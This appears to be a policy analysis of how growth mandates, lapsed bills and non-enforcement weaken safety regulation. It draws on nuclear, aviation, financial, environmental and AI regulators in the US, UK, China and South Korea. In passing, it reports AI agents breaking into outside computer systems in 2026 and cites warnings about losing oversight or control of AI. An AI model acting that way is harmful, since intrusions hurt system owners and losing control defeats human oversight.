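Legislators can change how a safety law is enforced without changing its safety duties by also requiring the regulator to promote growth. The officials who apply the law then have to consider investment, exports or the size of an industry as well as safety. How much this changes their decisions depends partly on how legislators word the requirement.

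### What the wording requires

A primary objective is an aim the regulator exists to advance. If safety and growth are both primary, the regulator can trade some of one for more of the other. If growth is a secondary objective, the regulator must promote it as far as it reasonably can, but only in ways that also serve the primary aim. A duty to "have regard" to growth is weaker still, because the regulator only has to consider growth seriously before it decides. A court will usually check whether it did so and let the regulator decide how much weight to give growth.

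Suppose a regulator can choose among three testing rules, scored out of 100 with invented numbers, and thinks a safety score of 90 is good enough.

| | Safety | Growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Medium rule | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Light rule | 75 | 90 | 165 |

If safety and growth are equal primary objectives, the regulator picks the light rule, which has the highest combined score. If growth is a secondary objective, the regulator rejects the light rule as unsafe and picks the medium one. If it only has to have regard to growth, it can consider all three rules and still choose the strict one.

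The result under the secondary objective depends on the regulator treating 90 as safe enough, a threshold that no statute sets. If ministers appoint a new head who thinks 75 is safe enough, the same objective leads to the light rule. How well a secondary objective protects safety therefore depends on how much safety the regulator considers adequate.

### Are two jobs worse than one?

After a disaster, investigators often blame a regulator's conflicting jobs. The Minerals Management Service, a well-known American example, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated rig safety. The Obama administration split the agency into three after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill.

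The political scientist Christopher Carrigan tested the idea behind that decision in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). Using performance ratings that the George W. Bush White House gave to federal programmes, he found that regulators that also had other duties did worse on average than those that only regulated. This gives the idea some support, though the ratings measured how well officials managed a programme more than how many accidents they prevented.

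Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service made him doubt that explanation. The staff who collected the revenue worked largely apart from those who oversaw the rigs, so the money was unlikely to have corrupted the inspections. The agency did favour drilling, but so had presidents, Congress and much of the public for decades. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians. Carrigan also argues that splitting an agency makes it harder to coordinate tasks that affect each other, such as choosing where to drill and deciding how to drill safely.

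If he is right, a growth mandate may be more a result of a turn to competitiveness than a cause of weak regulation. Removing the mandate would then do little while the politics stayed the same. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and British finance have each gained or lost such a mandate at least once, so their histories offer a rough test of this idea.

### Nuclear power

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting the industry and licensing its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics, including some of the commission's own experts, were accusing it of playing down doubts about the systems that cool a reactor core in an emergency. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, moving promotion to a body that later became part of the Energy Department and licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

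After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that traces of the old promotional outlook remained in the NRC, which had inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff. The NRC then tightened its rules considerably, so the accident may have done more to make regulation stricter than the earlier separation of regulation from promotion.

Fifty years after the split, large majorities in both parties passed the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use or benefits of nuclear energy. The NRC says the new statement, issued in January 2025, still focuses on safety and security but also recognises the agency's role in enabling nuclear technology.

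The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) quotes the act but goes well beyond it, declaring that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This gives the NRC a reason to care how many reactors get built, which it could ignore if it only had to avoid unnecessary limits. Trump couldn't rewrite the NRC's statute by order, but he could change who ran the agency, and three weeks after the order he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its Democratic commissioners.

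Trump's main argument in the order is that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that have since been completed, while only two authorised after that have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC's aversion to risk. That can only be part of the explanation, because the NRC has also licensed several reactors that companies then decided not to build, mostly because of cost, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s than utilities had expected. But slow licensing does make reactors more expensive, and Trump fairly complains that the NRC bills applicants by the hour and so earns more from a longer review.

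Under the order, the NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months. It can't meet this deadline by rejecting unfinished applications, because a "reasonably diligent applicant" must be able to succeed in the time allowed. Caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines. For example, if the NRC charges $300 an hour and a cap covers 20,000 hours, a problem that takes reviewers another 5,000 hours leaves the agency to find $1.5 million elsewhere. The old system rewarded slowness, but now the agency bears the cost of asking more questions once it reaches the cap. A fee proposal of March 2026 included fixed caps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists a final fee rule in effect since August.

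The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In March, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rules, three of them complete. The agency finished more in the autumn, but the two proposals most important for safety had no known final version when the deadline passed.

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
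|---|---|
| Reuse of safety data from government test reactors | Final rule in October |
| Contested licensing hearings | Final rule on 3 November, for cases announced from 3 December |
| Reviews by the expert safety committee | Rule published on 17 November, due to take effect in February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July |
| Reactor licensing and oversight | Still a proposal in September |

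The licensing proposal is the broadest, and the NRC calls it the most comprehensive update in decades. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it as part of a shift towards encouraging new nuclear power.

Public consultation has moderated some of the changes at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its hearings rule sets strict deadlines, and the agency expects most cases to end within about 11 to 13.5 months. But National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, and to make objectors argue their whole case before it had agreed to hear them. Critics also feared that letting applicants reuse test data from the Departments of Energy and Defense would lead the NRC to rely on those departments' judgements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor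 license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency responded by adding a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, loses more of its role. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications to extend the lives of old reactors, and the committee will stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the savings at about $390,000 a year. That is trivial compared with the billions a single reactor costs, so the case for the cut has to be that it speeds up licensing. The NRC published the rule through a fast procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial, so significant objections by 17 December would stop the rule from taking effect automatically.

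The dispute over radiation is the best test of whether the revision weakens the rules or corrects them. American law limits a nuclear worker's dose to 50 millisieverts a year, but employers must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If cheap shielding would cut a worker's dose from 20 millisieverts to 5, the employer normally has to install it, even though 20 is within the limit. The NRC proposes to keep the limits but replace the second rule with set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

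He is right that the rule is ambiguous, because a company can never be certain that it has done everything reasonable. Whether the change would lead to more deaths depends on how small doses affect health. The present rule assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. If so, cutting a dose from 20 to 5 removes three-quarters of the added risk. If there is a threshold above 20, the money spent on shielding is wasted. Trump's order says the no-threshold model lacks a sound scientific basis, but in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon it. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in three countries and found that cancer deaths rose with dose, including at low doses. The evidence for the order's position has therefore not grown stronger since the NRC's decision, while the government's wish for more reactors has grown, partly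 to power AI data centres. Dropping the principle would be erosion by the test of new information, although Nieh expects little change at existing plants.

The NRC is also losing the staff who would notice problems. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most experienced, and the White House wants to cut almost 200 more jobs.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double role from 1958, when Congress made it responsible for both promoting air travel and keeping it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too protective of a fast-growing low-cost airline, and Congress removed the promotion mandate that autumn. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they didn't expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted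 to address the public perception that its two roles conflicted.

The FAA's continued reliance on manufacturers is therefore not very surprising. For decades it had let selected company employees check designs on its behalf. From 2005 it moved to a system in which authorised companies chose and managed those employees themselves. In early October 2018, Congress told the FAA to make fuller use of this delegation, partly to help American manufacturers bring aircraft to market faster.

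Later that month, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. FAA officials hadn't fully understood how powerful the software had become, and congressional investigators found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important concerns.

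So the FAA still made the kind of mistake people expect from a regulator with a mandate to promote its industry, 22 years after formally losing that mandate. This fits Carrigan's doubts well. Money and expertise explain much of it. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. American airlines also had no large fatal crash between early 2009 and early 2025, so delegation had not made flying dangerous in general.

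In December 2020, Congress tightened aircraft certification by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also gave the FAA the power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and barred the FAA from delegating checks on certain critical features until it had examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

Congress loosened one part of that law within two years, even though the crashes that prompted it had killed 346 people. The law required aircraft certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two new versions of the MAX by then and said that redesigning them would be costly. Congress exempted both, in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The FAA has also begun to return powers it took from Boeing after the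 crashes, and since September 2025 has again let the company issue some final airworthiness certificates. This may be reasonable if Boeing's work has improved.

### UK finance

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator, had the weakest kind of growth instruction when it failed. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave it four objectives, including market confidence and consumer protection, but not growth. The FSA also had to have regard to several principles, one of which was the desirability of keeping Britain competitive.

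After the banking crisis of 2007–2009, many people blamed that principle for the FSA's light-touch supervision. The FSA's own report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland described broader pressure from politicians, over several years, to avoid burdening the City of London. In 2005, Tony Blair had publicly complained that respectable companies found the regulator inhibiting. A prime minister's complaint probably carried more weight than one item on a list of principles, but the list made it harder for the FSA to reply that competitiveness was outside its remit.

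Parliament abolished the FSA in 2012 and left competitiveness out of the instructions to its successors, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. By 2019, Brexit had revived the idea of a competitiveness duty, and Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that the earlier attempt had not ended well. In 2023, Parliament gave both regulators a stronger duty than the FSA's, a secondary objective to support the competitiveness and medium- to long-term growth of the British economy, subject to international standards. It also required them to publish reports on how they had advanced this objective.

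The reports matter because officials who must report on growth are likely to spend more time on it, and faster approvals are easier to report than prevented failures.

The objective has visibly affected at least one large decision. In January 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed new international capital rules for banks by a year, to January 2027, citing competitiveness and growth as well as uncertainty about American plans. It might well have waited even without the objective, since British banks would have been at a disadvantage if American ones faced lighter rules. The Federal Reserve, which has no such objective, is also reducing capital requirements.

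Across the three histories, the formal growth mandate seems to matter somewhat, but less than one might expect. Regulators without one have also leaned towards industry when politicians wanted them to. The mandate gives officials a public reason for doing so, and gives ministers grounds to criticise or replace those who resist. If politicians become worried about safety again, a regulator with a growth objective still has to follow it until Parliament changes the law.

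### Britain's growth duty and AI

Britain has no general AI regulator, but the growth duty already applies to AI through regulators that Parliament set up for other purposes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive governments since 2018 avoided regulating the technology itself and left AI to the bodies that oversee its uses, such as those for data protection, communications and finance.

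Since 2017, the Deregulation Act 2015 has required many British regulators, including the Information Commissioner and the Health and Safety Executive, to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. They must also consider whether action is necessary and proportionate. In 2024, the government extended the growth duty to the communications regulator Ofcom, which enforces online safety law. A 2025 law also requires the Information Commissioner to consider innovation and competition.

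These growth duties are the mildest kind of legal instruction, and a regulator can follow them and still fine an AI company. But ministers have also put pressure on regulators. In December 2024, they wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to boost growth. A month later, they replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business. Data-protection officials deciding whether to investigate an AI start-up will have noticed this pressure.

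### A bill that never appeared

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won a large majority the next month, and by September the government was drafting a bill. According to media reports, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The commitments, which 16 companies had made in Seoul, included assessing a model's risks, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining how they would stay below them.

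The plan had fairly broad support, but even its supporters advised caution. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, backed binding duties for well-resourced developers. It also rated the public-safety risks of the models available at the time as low, warned against rushing, and argued that the AI Safety Institute should never become a regulator because companies would trust it less.

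The government then let work on the promised AI bill lapse without announcing that it had abandoned it. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. A long dispute in Parliament over AI and copyright used up time and goodwill, and Keir Starmer's ministers had made AI central to their growth plans. It isn't clear how much each reason contributed. There was still no AI bill when the next parliamentary session began in May 2026, and Mondaq reported no progress in September under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

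British ministers could drop the bill by doing nothing because, as with the EU's abandoned liability rules, there was no statute to amend. The political damage to them, K in the earlier model, came from breaking a manifesto promise that few voters remembered. The government never published the bill's text, so nobody can measure exactly what Britain lost.

The loss may have been modest at first. The largest developers have since followed European and Californian rules on safety plans, and a British duty to do much the same would have added little. A legal right for the institute to examine models would have been worth more, because its access still depends on developers, who can withdraw it. Mondaq reports that Anthropic recently chose not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. By October, the institute had regained early access to major American models, according to ITPro's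 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### The calls for a statute

After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, pressure for a law returned. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. One of its members, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, though bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

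The most detailed proposal came from the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. According to SCL's summary, the committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop an unsafe release. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a statutory regulator separate from the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). The regulator would be able to pause dangerous training runs, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

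Separating the tester from the enforcer would preserve the trust that the Tony Blair Institute wanted to protect, and no single body would have to both court AI companies and punish them. But the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, opens its case with an estimate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Ministers used the same reasoning in October to justify an extra £120 million for the institute, arguing in a statement quoted in AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the economic opportunities depend on resilience to threats. This argument may persuade a finance ministry, but it also makes protection conditional, because the government's stated reason for a safeguard would no longer hold if the safeguard turned out to slow growth.

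Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has resisted a general AI law. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about the copyright claim, and one said the minister was overstating it. A developer who copies material without permission risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't address safety, so a company could buy all its training data lawfully and still build an unsafe model.

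Narayan's better argument is that most of the technology comes from abroad. Britain can't easily stop an American company from training a model in Texas, and strict rules might delay British access to that model. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain reached 7% without an AI statute, so the EU's stricter rules might explain only the difference of about four percentage points, and other European laws probably account for some of that.

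### The clause in the cyber bill

On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment in the House of Lords to add a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already close to passing. The bill updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment should help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent others, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

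Accounts of the clause differ widely. Smith warns that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered simply because a British power company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, argues that the clause does far too little. It lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked the minister in November what the clause would capture, he said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, but his objection about near misses is sound.

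Both could turn out to be right, because much depends on the regulations ministers write later. A future government that wanted strict oversight could probably use the clause to impose much of it, while one more interested in investment could write narrow regulations or none. Unlike the bill promised in 2024, the clause doesn't make companies' safety commitments binding. It also doesn't create an AI regulator.

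On 30 November, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to have involved AI, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute had written to him the day before, saying that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. But the institute was highly uncertain whether systems would ever improve themselves without human help, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham wants other countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. He will seek this agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked AI companies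 to be transparent.

He did not promise a domestic AI bill. The cyber bill was still not law at the start of December, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* described it as upcoming. The next chance to announce a full AI bill is the next King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. Mondaq expects that speech in late 2027 at the earliest.

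## Laws left in force but not enforced

A regulator with a growth objective still enforces its safety law, even if less strictly. A government can also stop enforcing a law without changing it.

A regulator may choose not to enforce a law, or it may have lost the capacity to enforce it. If the government later wants to resume enforcement, a new head can reverse a policy of non-enforcement within weeks, but may need years to rebuild a team of specialists.

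Leaving a law unenforced attracts less notice than repealing it. A repeal needs a vote on a known date, so journalists can report it and opponents can organize against it. When a regulator stops opening cases, there is no such date. The companies that benefit won't complain, and the people who are harmed may never learn that an inspector should have come. Even large staff losses can attract little notice. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost 4,365 employees in the early 1980s, but *EPA History (1970-1985)* (Wisman 1985) puts the number of dismissals at only 236. The other 4,129 left through attrition, meaning they resigned or retired and the agency didn't replace them.

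### How to detect it

Outsiders can watch a regulator's staff, budget, inspections, cases and penalties, but any one of these figures can mislead. The number of cases, for example, is the product of four things:

cases = companies covered × share inspected × share of those in breach × share of breaches pursued.

A fall in enforcement cases may mean that companies are breaking the law less often or that the regulator is inspecting fewer of them. Suppose a law covers 1,000 companies, and each year the regulator inspects 20% of them, finds a quarter of those in breach and pursues 80% of the breaches. That makes 40 cases a year. If the number falls to 20 and inspectors are finding fewer breaches despite being as busy and thorough as before, compliance has probably improved. If inspections have also halved, the fall in cases is no evidence of better behaviour.

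Penalty totals are an unreliable measure of enforcement. South Korea's privacy regulator imposed 680.4 billion won in fines in the first half of 2026, about four times its total for all of 2025, according to 이 in *개인정보위 "9월부터 징벌적 과징금 시행…AI 원본활용 특례로 혁신 지원"*. But 624.7 billion won of that came from one case, a huge data leak at the online retailer Coupang. The remaining fines totaled 55.7 billion won, a slower pace than in 2025.

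Cuts to staff and budgets are often the earliest sign that enforcement is weakening, because they can come before the number of cases falls. Inspections under AI laws will mostly involve questioning developers, reading their documents or testing their models. The European Commission's recent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore a sign of enforcement, whether or not fines follow.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981–83

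Congress passed most of the main American environmental laws in the 1970s and left the EPA to enforce them. Ronald Reagan then won the presidency on a promise of relief from regulation. In May 1981, Anne Gorsuch (later Burford) became head of the EPA. She thought it had far too many employees and asked to cut its budget from $1.355 billion to $975 million. By Wisman's account, the White House budget office wanted even deeper cuts, and Gorsuch appealed to Reagan to prevent them.

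Dowd gathered figures on the agency's decline for Time magazine while the dispute was still going on.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,075 when Reagan took office | 10,396 in the fiscal 1983 budget | −26% |
| Hazardous-waste enforcement staff | 311 in 1981 | 75 in 1983 | −76% |
| Hazardous-waste enforcement budget | $11.4 million in 1981 | $2.3 million in 1983 | −80% |
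| Civil pollution cases sent to the Justice Department | 200 in fiscal 1980 | 100 in 1982 | −50% |

The cuts to enforcement were much deeper than anyone could tell from the total number of employees. Dowd also reported that inspections of chemical companies and hazardous-waste sites had fallen sharply, and that the agency had almost stopped enforcing the Safe Drinking Water Act.

Gorsuch objected to being judged by enforcement actions instead of results, which she called "bean counting," according to High Country News. She had a point, since a regulator that persuades companies to clean up may need few lawsuits. But it has to inspect those companies to know whether persuasion is working, and the EPA was inspecting less.

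One contemporary review is more favourable to her. In *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982), Congress's auditors at the GAO examined whether the EPA had followed a reasonable procedure in withdrawing 43 enforcement cases it had sent to the Justice Department. They found no obvious impropriety in any of the withdrawals and accepted the agency's explanation that it wanted to concentrate on the most significant cases, but criticised it for leaving some files without the usual documents. They reviewed only the procedure and didn't judge whether the withdrawals led to more pollution.

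Congress was more worried about Superfund, a programme it had created in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste sites and make the responsible companies pay. The EPA published its list of the worst sites a year and a half late. Critics said it had settled with some companies for less than the cleanup cost. It also gave one company a blanket exemption from future federal action over a California dump that had exploded. Someone who only counted settlements would record each one as a success.

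House subcommittees demanded internal documents on enforcement at 160 sites. Gorsuch refused to hand them over, on the White House's instructions, and in December 1982 the House voted to hold her in contempt. The Justice Department declined to prosecute her and instead sued to stop Congress, but the judge dismissed the case. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March 1983. Rita Lavelle, who had run Superfund, later went to prison for perjury.

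Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head. A former Justice Department lawyer, writing for the Environmental Law Institute, credits his second term with beginning the "heyday of environmental enforcement". By the mid-1980s, the agency was sending the Justice Department more civil cases than it had in 1980. Ruckelshaus could rebuild enforcement without asking Congress for new powers because the main environmental statutes had survived. In 1984, Congress tightened the hazardous-waste law and left the agency less discretion in applying it.

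Noise control did not recover. The Noise Control Act of 1972 stayed on the books, but the EPA's noise office lost its funding in the same period. *Noise that Annoys* attributes this to the Reagan administration abruptly ending the money, while Wisman describes a gradual run-down after Congress failed to renew the programme's authorisation. *Noise that Annoys* reports that work on federal noise standards for transport stopped and nobody revived it. A surviving statute makes recovery possible, but it still needs political support. Toxic waste had caused national scandals by 1981, and the House was willing to fight the president over it, but noise had caused no comparable scandal.

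### What courts will review

While Congress was investigating the EPA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was in court for cancelling a car safety rule. The rule, issued in 1977, required carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, starting with the 1982 model year. The agency cancelled it in October 1981. Carmakers planned to use detachable automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and the agency argued that many people would detach them, so the rule might cost $1 billion and save few lives.

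In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that these reasons were inadequate. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which didn't depend on anyone wearing a belt. Five also rejected its reasoning about automatic belts. Unlike an ordinary belt, which has to be buckled on each trip, an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so it would protect people who forget to buckle up.

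The Court allowed the agency to change its mind, but required it to examine the evidence and justify cancelling a rule as carefully as it would justify a new one. The four other justices thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing costs and benefits within the limits set by Congress, but they agreed that the agency had to explain why it had ignored airbags.

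After the ruling, the government issued a new rule in 1984 that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year, five years later than first planned.

Two years after *State Farm*, in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court gave agencies much more freedom not to act. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges generally can't review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where its staff and money will do the most good. It also reasoned that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act. Judges can still review a refusal in some cases, such as when a statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court left open whether they can also step in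 when an agency's policy is so extreme that it abandons its legal responsibilities.

Heckler's reasoning is sensible for single cases, but together the two rulings make it legally safer for an agency to leave a rule unenforced than to repeal it. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeals its rule on keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, anyone with standing can sue and make it defend its reasons in court. A challenger will usually have no case if the commission instead keeps the rule and rarely checks whether plants follow it.

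### China's crackdown and its reversal

Chinese regulators left the country's internet platforms largely alone for years, then cracked down on them within months. In November 2020, they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. The competition regulator fined Alibaba, Ma's online retailer, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. The internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022.

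By then the leadership was already changing course. In March 2022, after share prices collapsed, Vice-Premier Liu He promised to finish the campaign soon and make policy more predictable. The economy grew by 3% that year, below the target of about 5.5%. In July 2023, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7 billion yuan and announced that the industry had fixed most of its prominent problems.

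Changes to the law itself would have given a misleading picture of enforcement. Higher maximum fines under the Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2022, just as the campaign against the platforms was winding down.

The government published the final rules on generative AI during this thaw, on 13 July 2023, a day after Premier Li Qiang met platform companies and encouraged them to innovate. Officials had softened the April draft's duty on training data and removed several other requirements. The final text did not itself require providers to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating forbidden content, or to check users' real identities. Officials also removed a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan and relied on penalties in other laws. They kept the demand that content uphold "core socialist values". These changes followed the same political turn as the platform rules,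 but they didn't weaken a law in force, because the April text was only a draft.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, attributes such swings to how power is organised. While top leaders want growth, agencies hesitate to act against successful companies, and problems build up. When the leaders signal that they want control, agencies compete to show loyalty and extend their own authority, so they go too far. News of the economic damage is slow to reach the leaders. Once it does, they signal again and the agencies retreat. Abiri also cites Zhang's view that China's AI rules are "strategically lenient" so that domestic companies don't fall behind in the global race.

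Alternatively, the leadership may have mainly wanted political control over the platforms and stopped once it had enough. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, before regulators closed the case. This reading would explain why officials relaxed the technical burdens in the AI rules but kept the political ones. It explains the timing less well, since Liu made his promise during a market panic, ten months before Ma gave up control. If Zhang is right, a serious accident or a wave of public anger could bring another sudden crackdown, this time on AI companies. If the leadership mainly wants control, companies that stay obedient may get away with a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

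### South Korea's grace period

Before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government announced that it would not enforce the law at first. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, describes South Korea as the first country to enforce a comprehensive national AI law. The Act requires companies to disclose AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of the most capable models have separate safety duties. The law applies to developers and service operators, including foreign ones, but not to private users. It also provides for government support to the AI industry.

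The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government would not investigate or sanction companies for at least a year, and that it might extend this period. After that, officials would fine a company only if it ignored an order to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. If compliance cost a company 100 million won, paying a single fine would be cheaper, so the law's effect will depend heavily on officials' willingness to investigate and keep issuing orders.

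In January, the government believed that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact and that no model anywhere met the criteria for the most capable ones. On that view, two of the law's three sets of safety duties applied to nobody, but companies were less sure. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. There were only about ten formal requests to confirm high-impact status, according to *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (서울신문, 2026).

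The government finished several measures that help the industry before it finished some of the safety rules. In July, companies with certified AI products gained advantages in public procurement, though according to 경향신문's *AI기본법 후속 법령 시행…생성성 AI 표시 의무 본격 시행*, the same package also gave more detail on labelling and high-impact AI. At the end of October, the ministry still hadn't adopted two notices, announced in March and July, on how companies should meet their safety duties. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, asked the ministry to finish them quickly. Its 19 requests also included an exemption for most AI that companies use only internally, so the group was asking for weaker duties as well as clearer instructions.

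Members of parliament have proposed both tightening and loosening the law. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills introduced in about six weeks that summer. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty.

In July, President Lee Jae-myung told officials that deferring penalties encouraged people to misuse AI-generated video, according to 박 in *李대통령 "AI 영상, 실제와 구별 안돼…악용 막아야"*. His example was someone who cuts the label out of a video and spreads the rest, but a vice-minister answered that the Act doesn't cover such people. Ending the grace period therefore wouldn't affect them unless Parliament also extended the law.

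### When leniency makes sense

심 reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that the regional policy head of Amazon Web Services, which sells AI and cloud computing in South Korea, called the country's policy of guidance before enforcement "the right order". The company has an interest in late fines, but the argument is reasonable. Early questions help officials learn where the law is unclear, and fining a company for misreading a vague rule does little for safety.

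In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and move to harsher steps if it fails. Persuasion works better when companies know that regulators can take those steps. Regulators also have to know which companies are ignoring them. By suspending investigations as well as fines, South Korea gave up one of the best ways to identify those companies. It could instead have inspected companies and told them privately what to fix.

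Officials can also justify a long grace period much more easily when delay does little harm. Hardly anyone suffers if a company labels a cartoon a few months late, but later enforcement can't protect a patient whom a badly supervised medical system has already injured.

Leniency becomes harder to defend as a law gets older. If a government extends a grace period because its own guidance is late, it has the same weak incentive to hurry as the EU had with its missing standards. If the guidance is ready and the government extends the period to help companies compete, it is eroding the law. South Korea's privacy fines show that it can be strict with technology companies. But Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister responsible for AI, said in September that the country was in no position to slow development, although he also promised clearer safeguards.

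The statute set the end date of the EU's first year without fines on general-purpose models. South Korea's grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and the government can extend it without a vote in parliament. The ministry hopes to finish its revised guidelines on high-impact AI that month but has given itself until mid-2027.

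## Provisions that make a statute hard to undo

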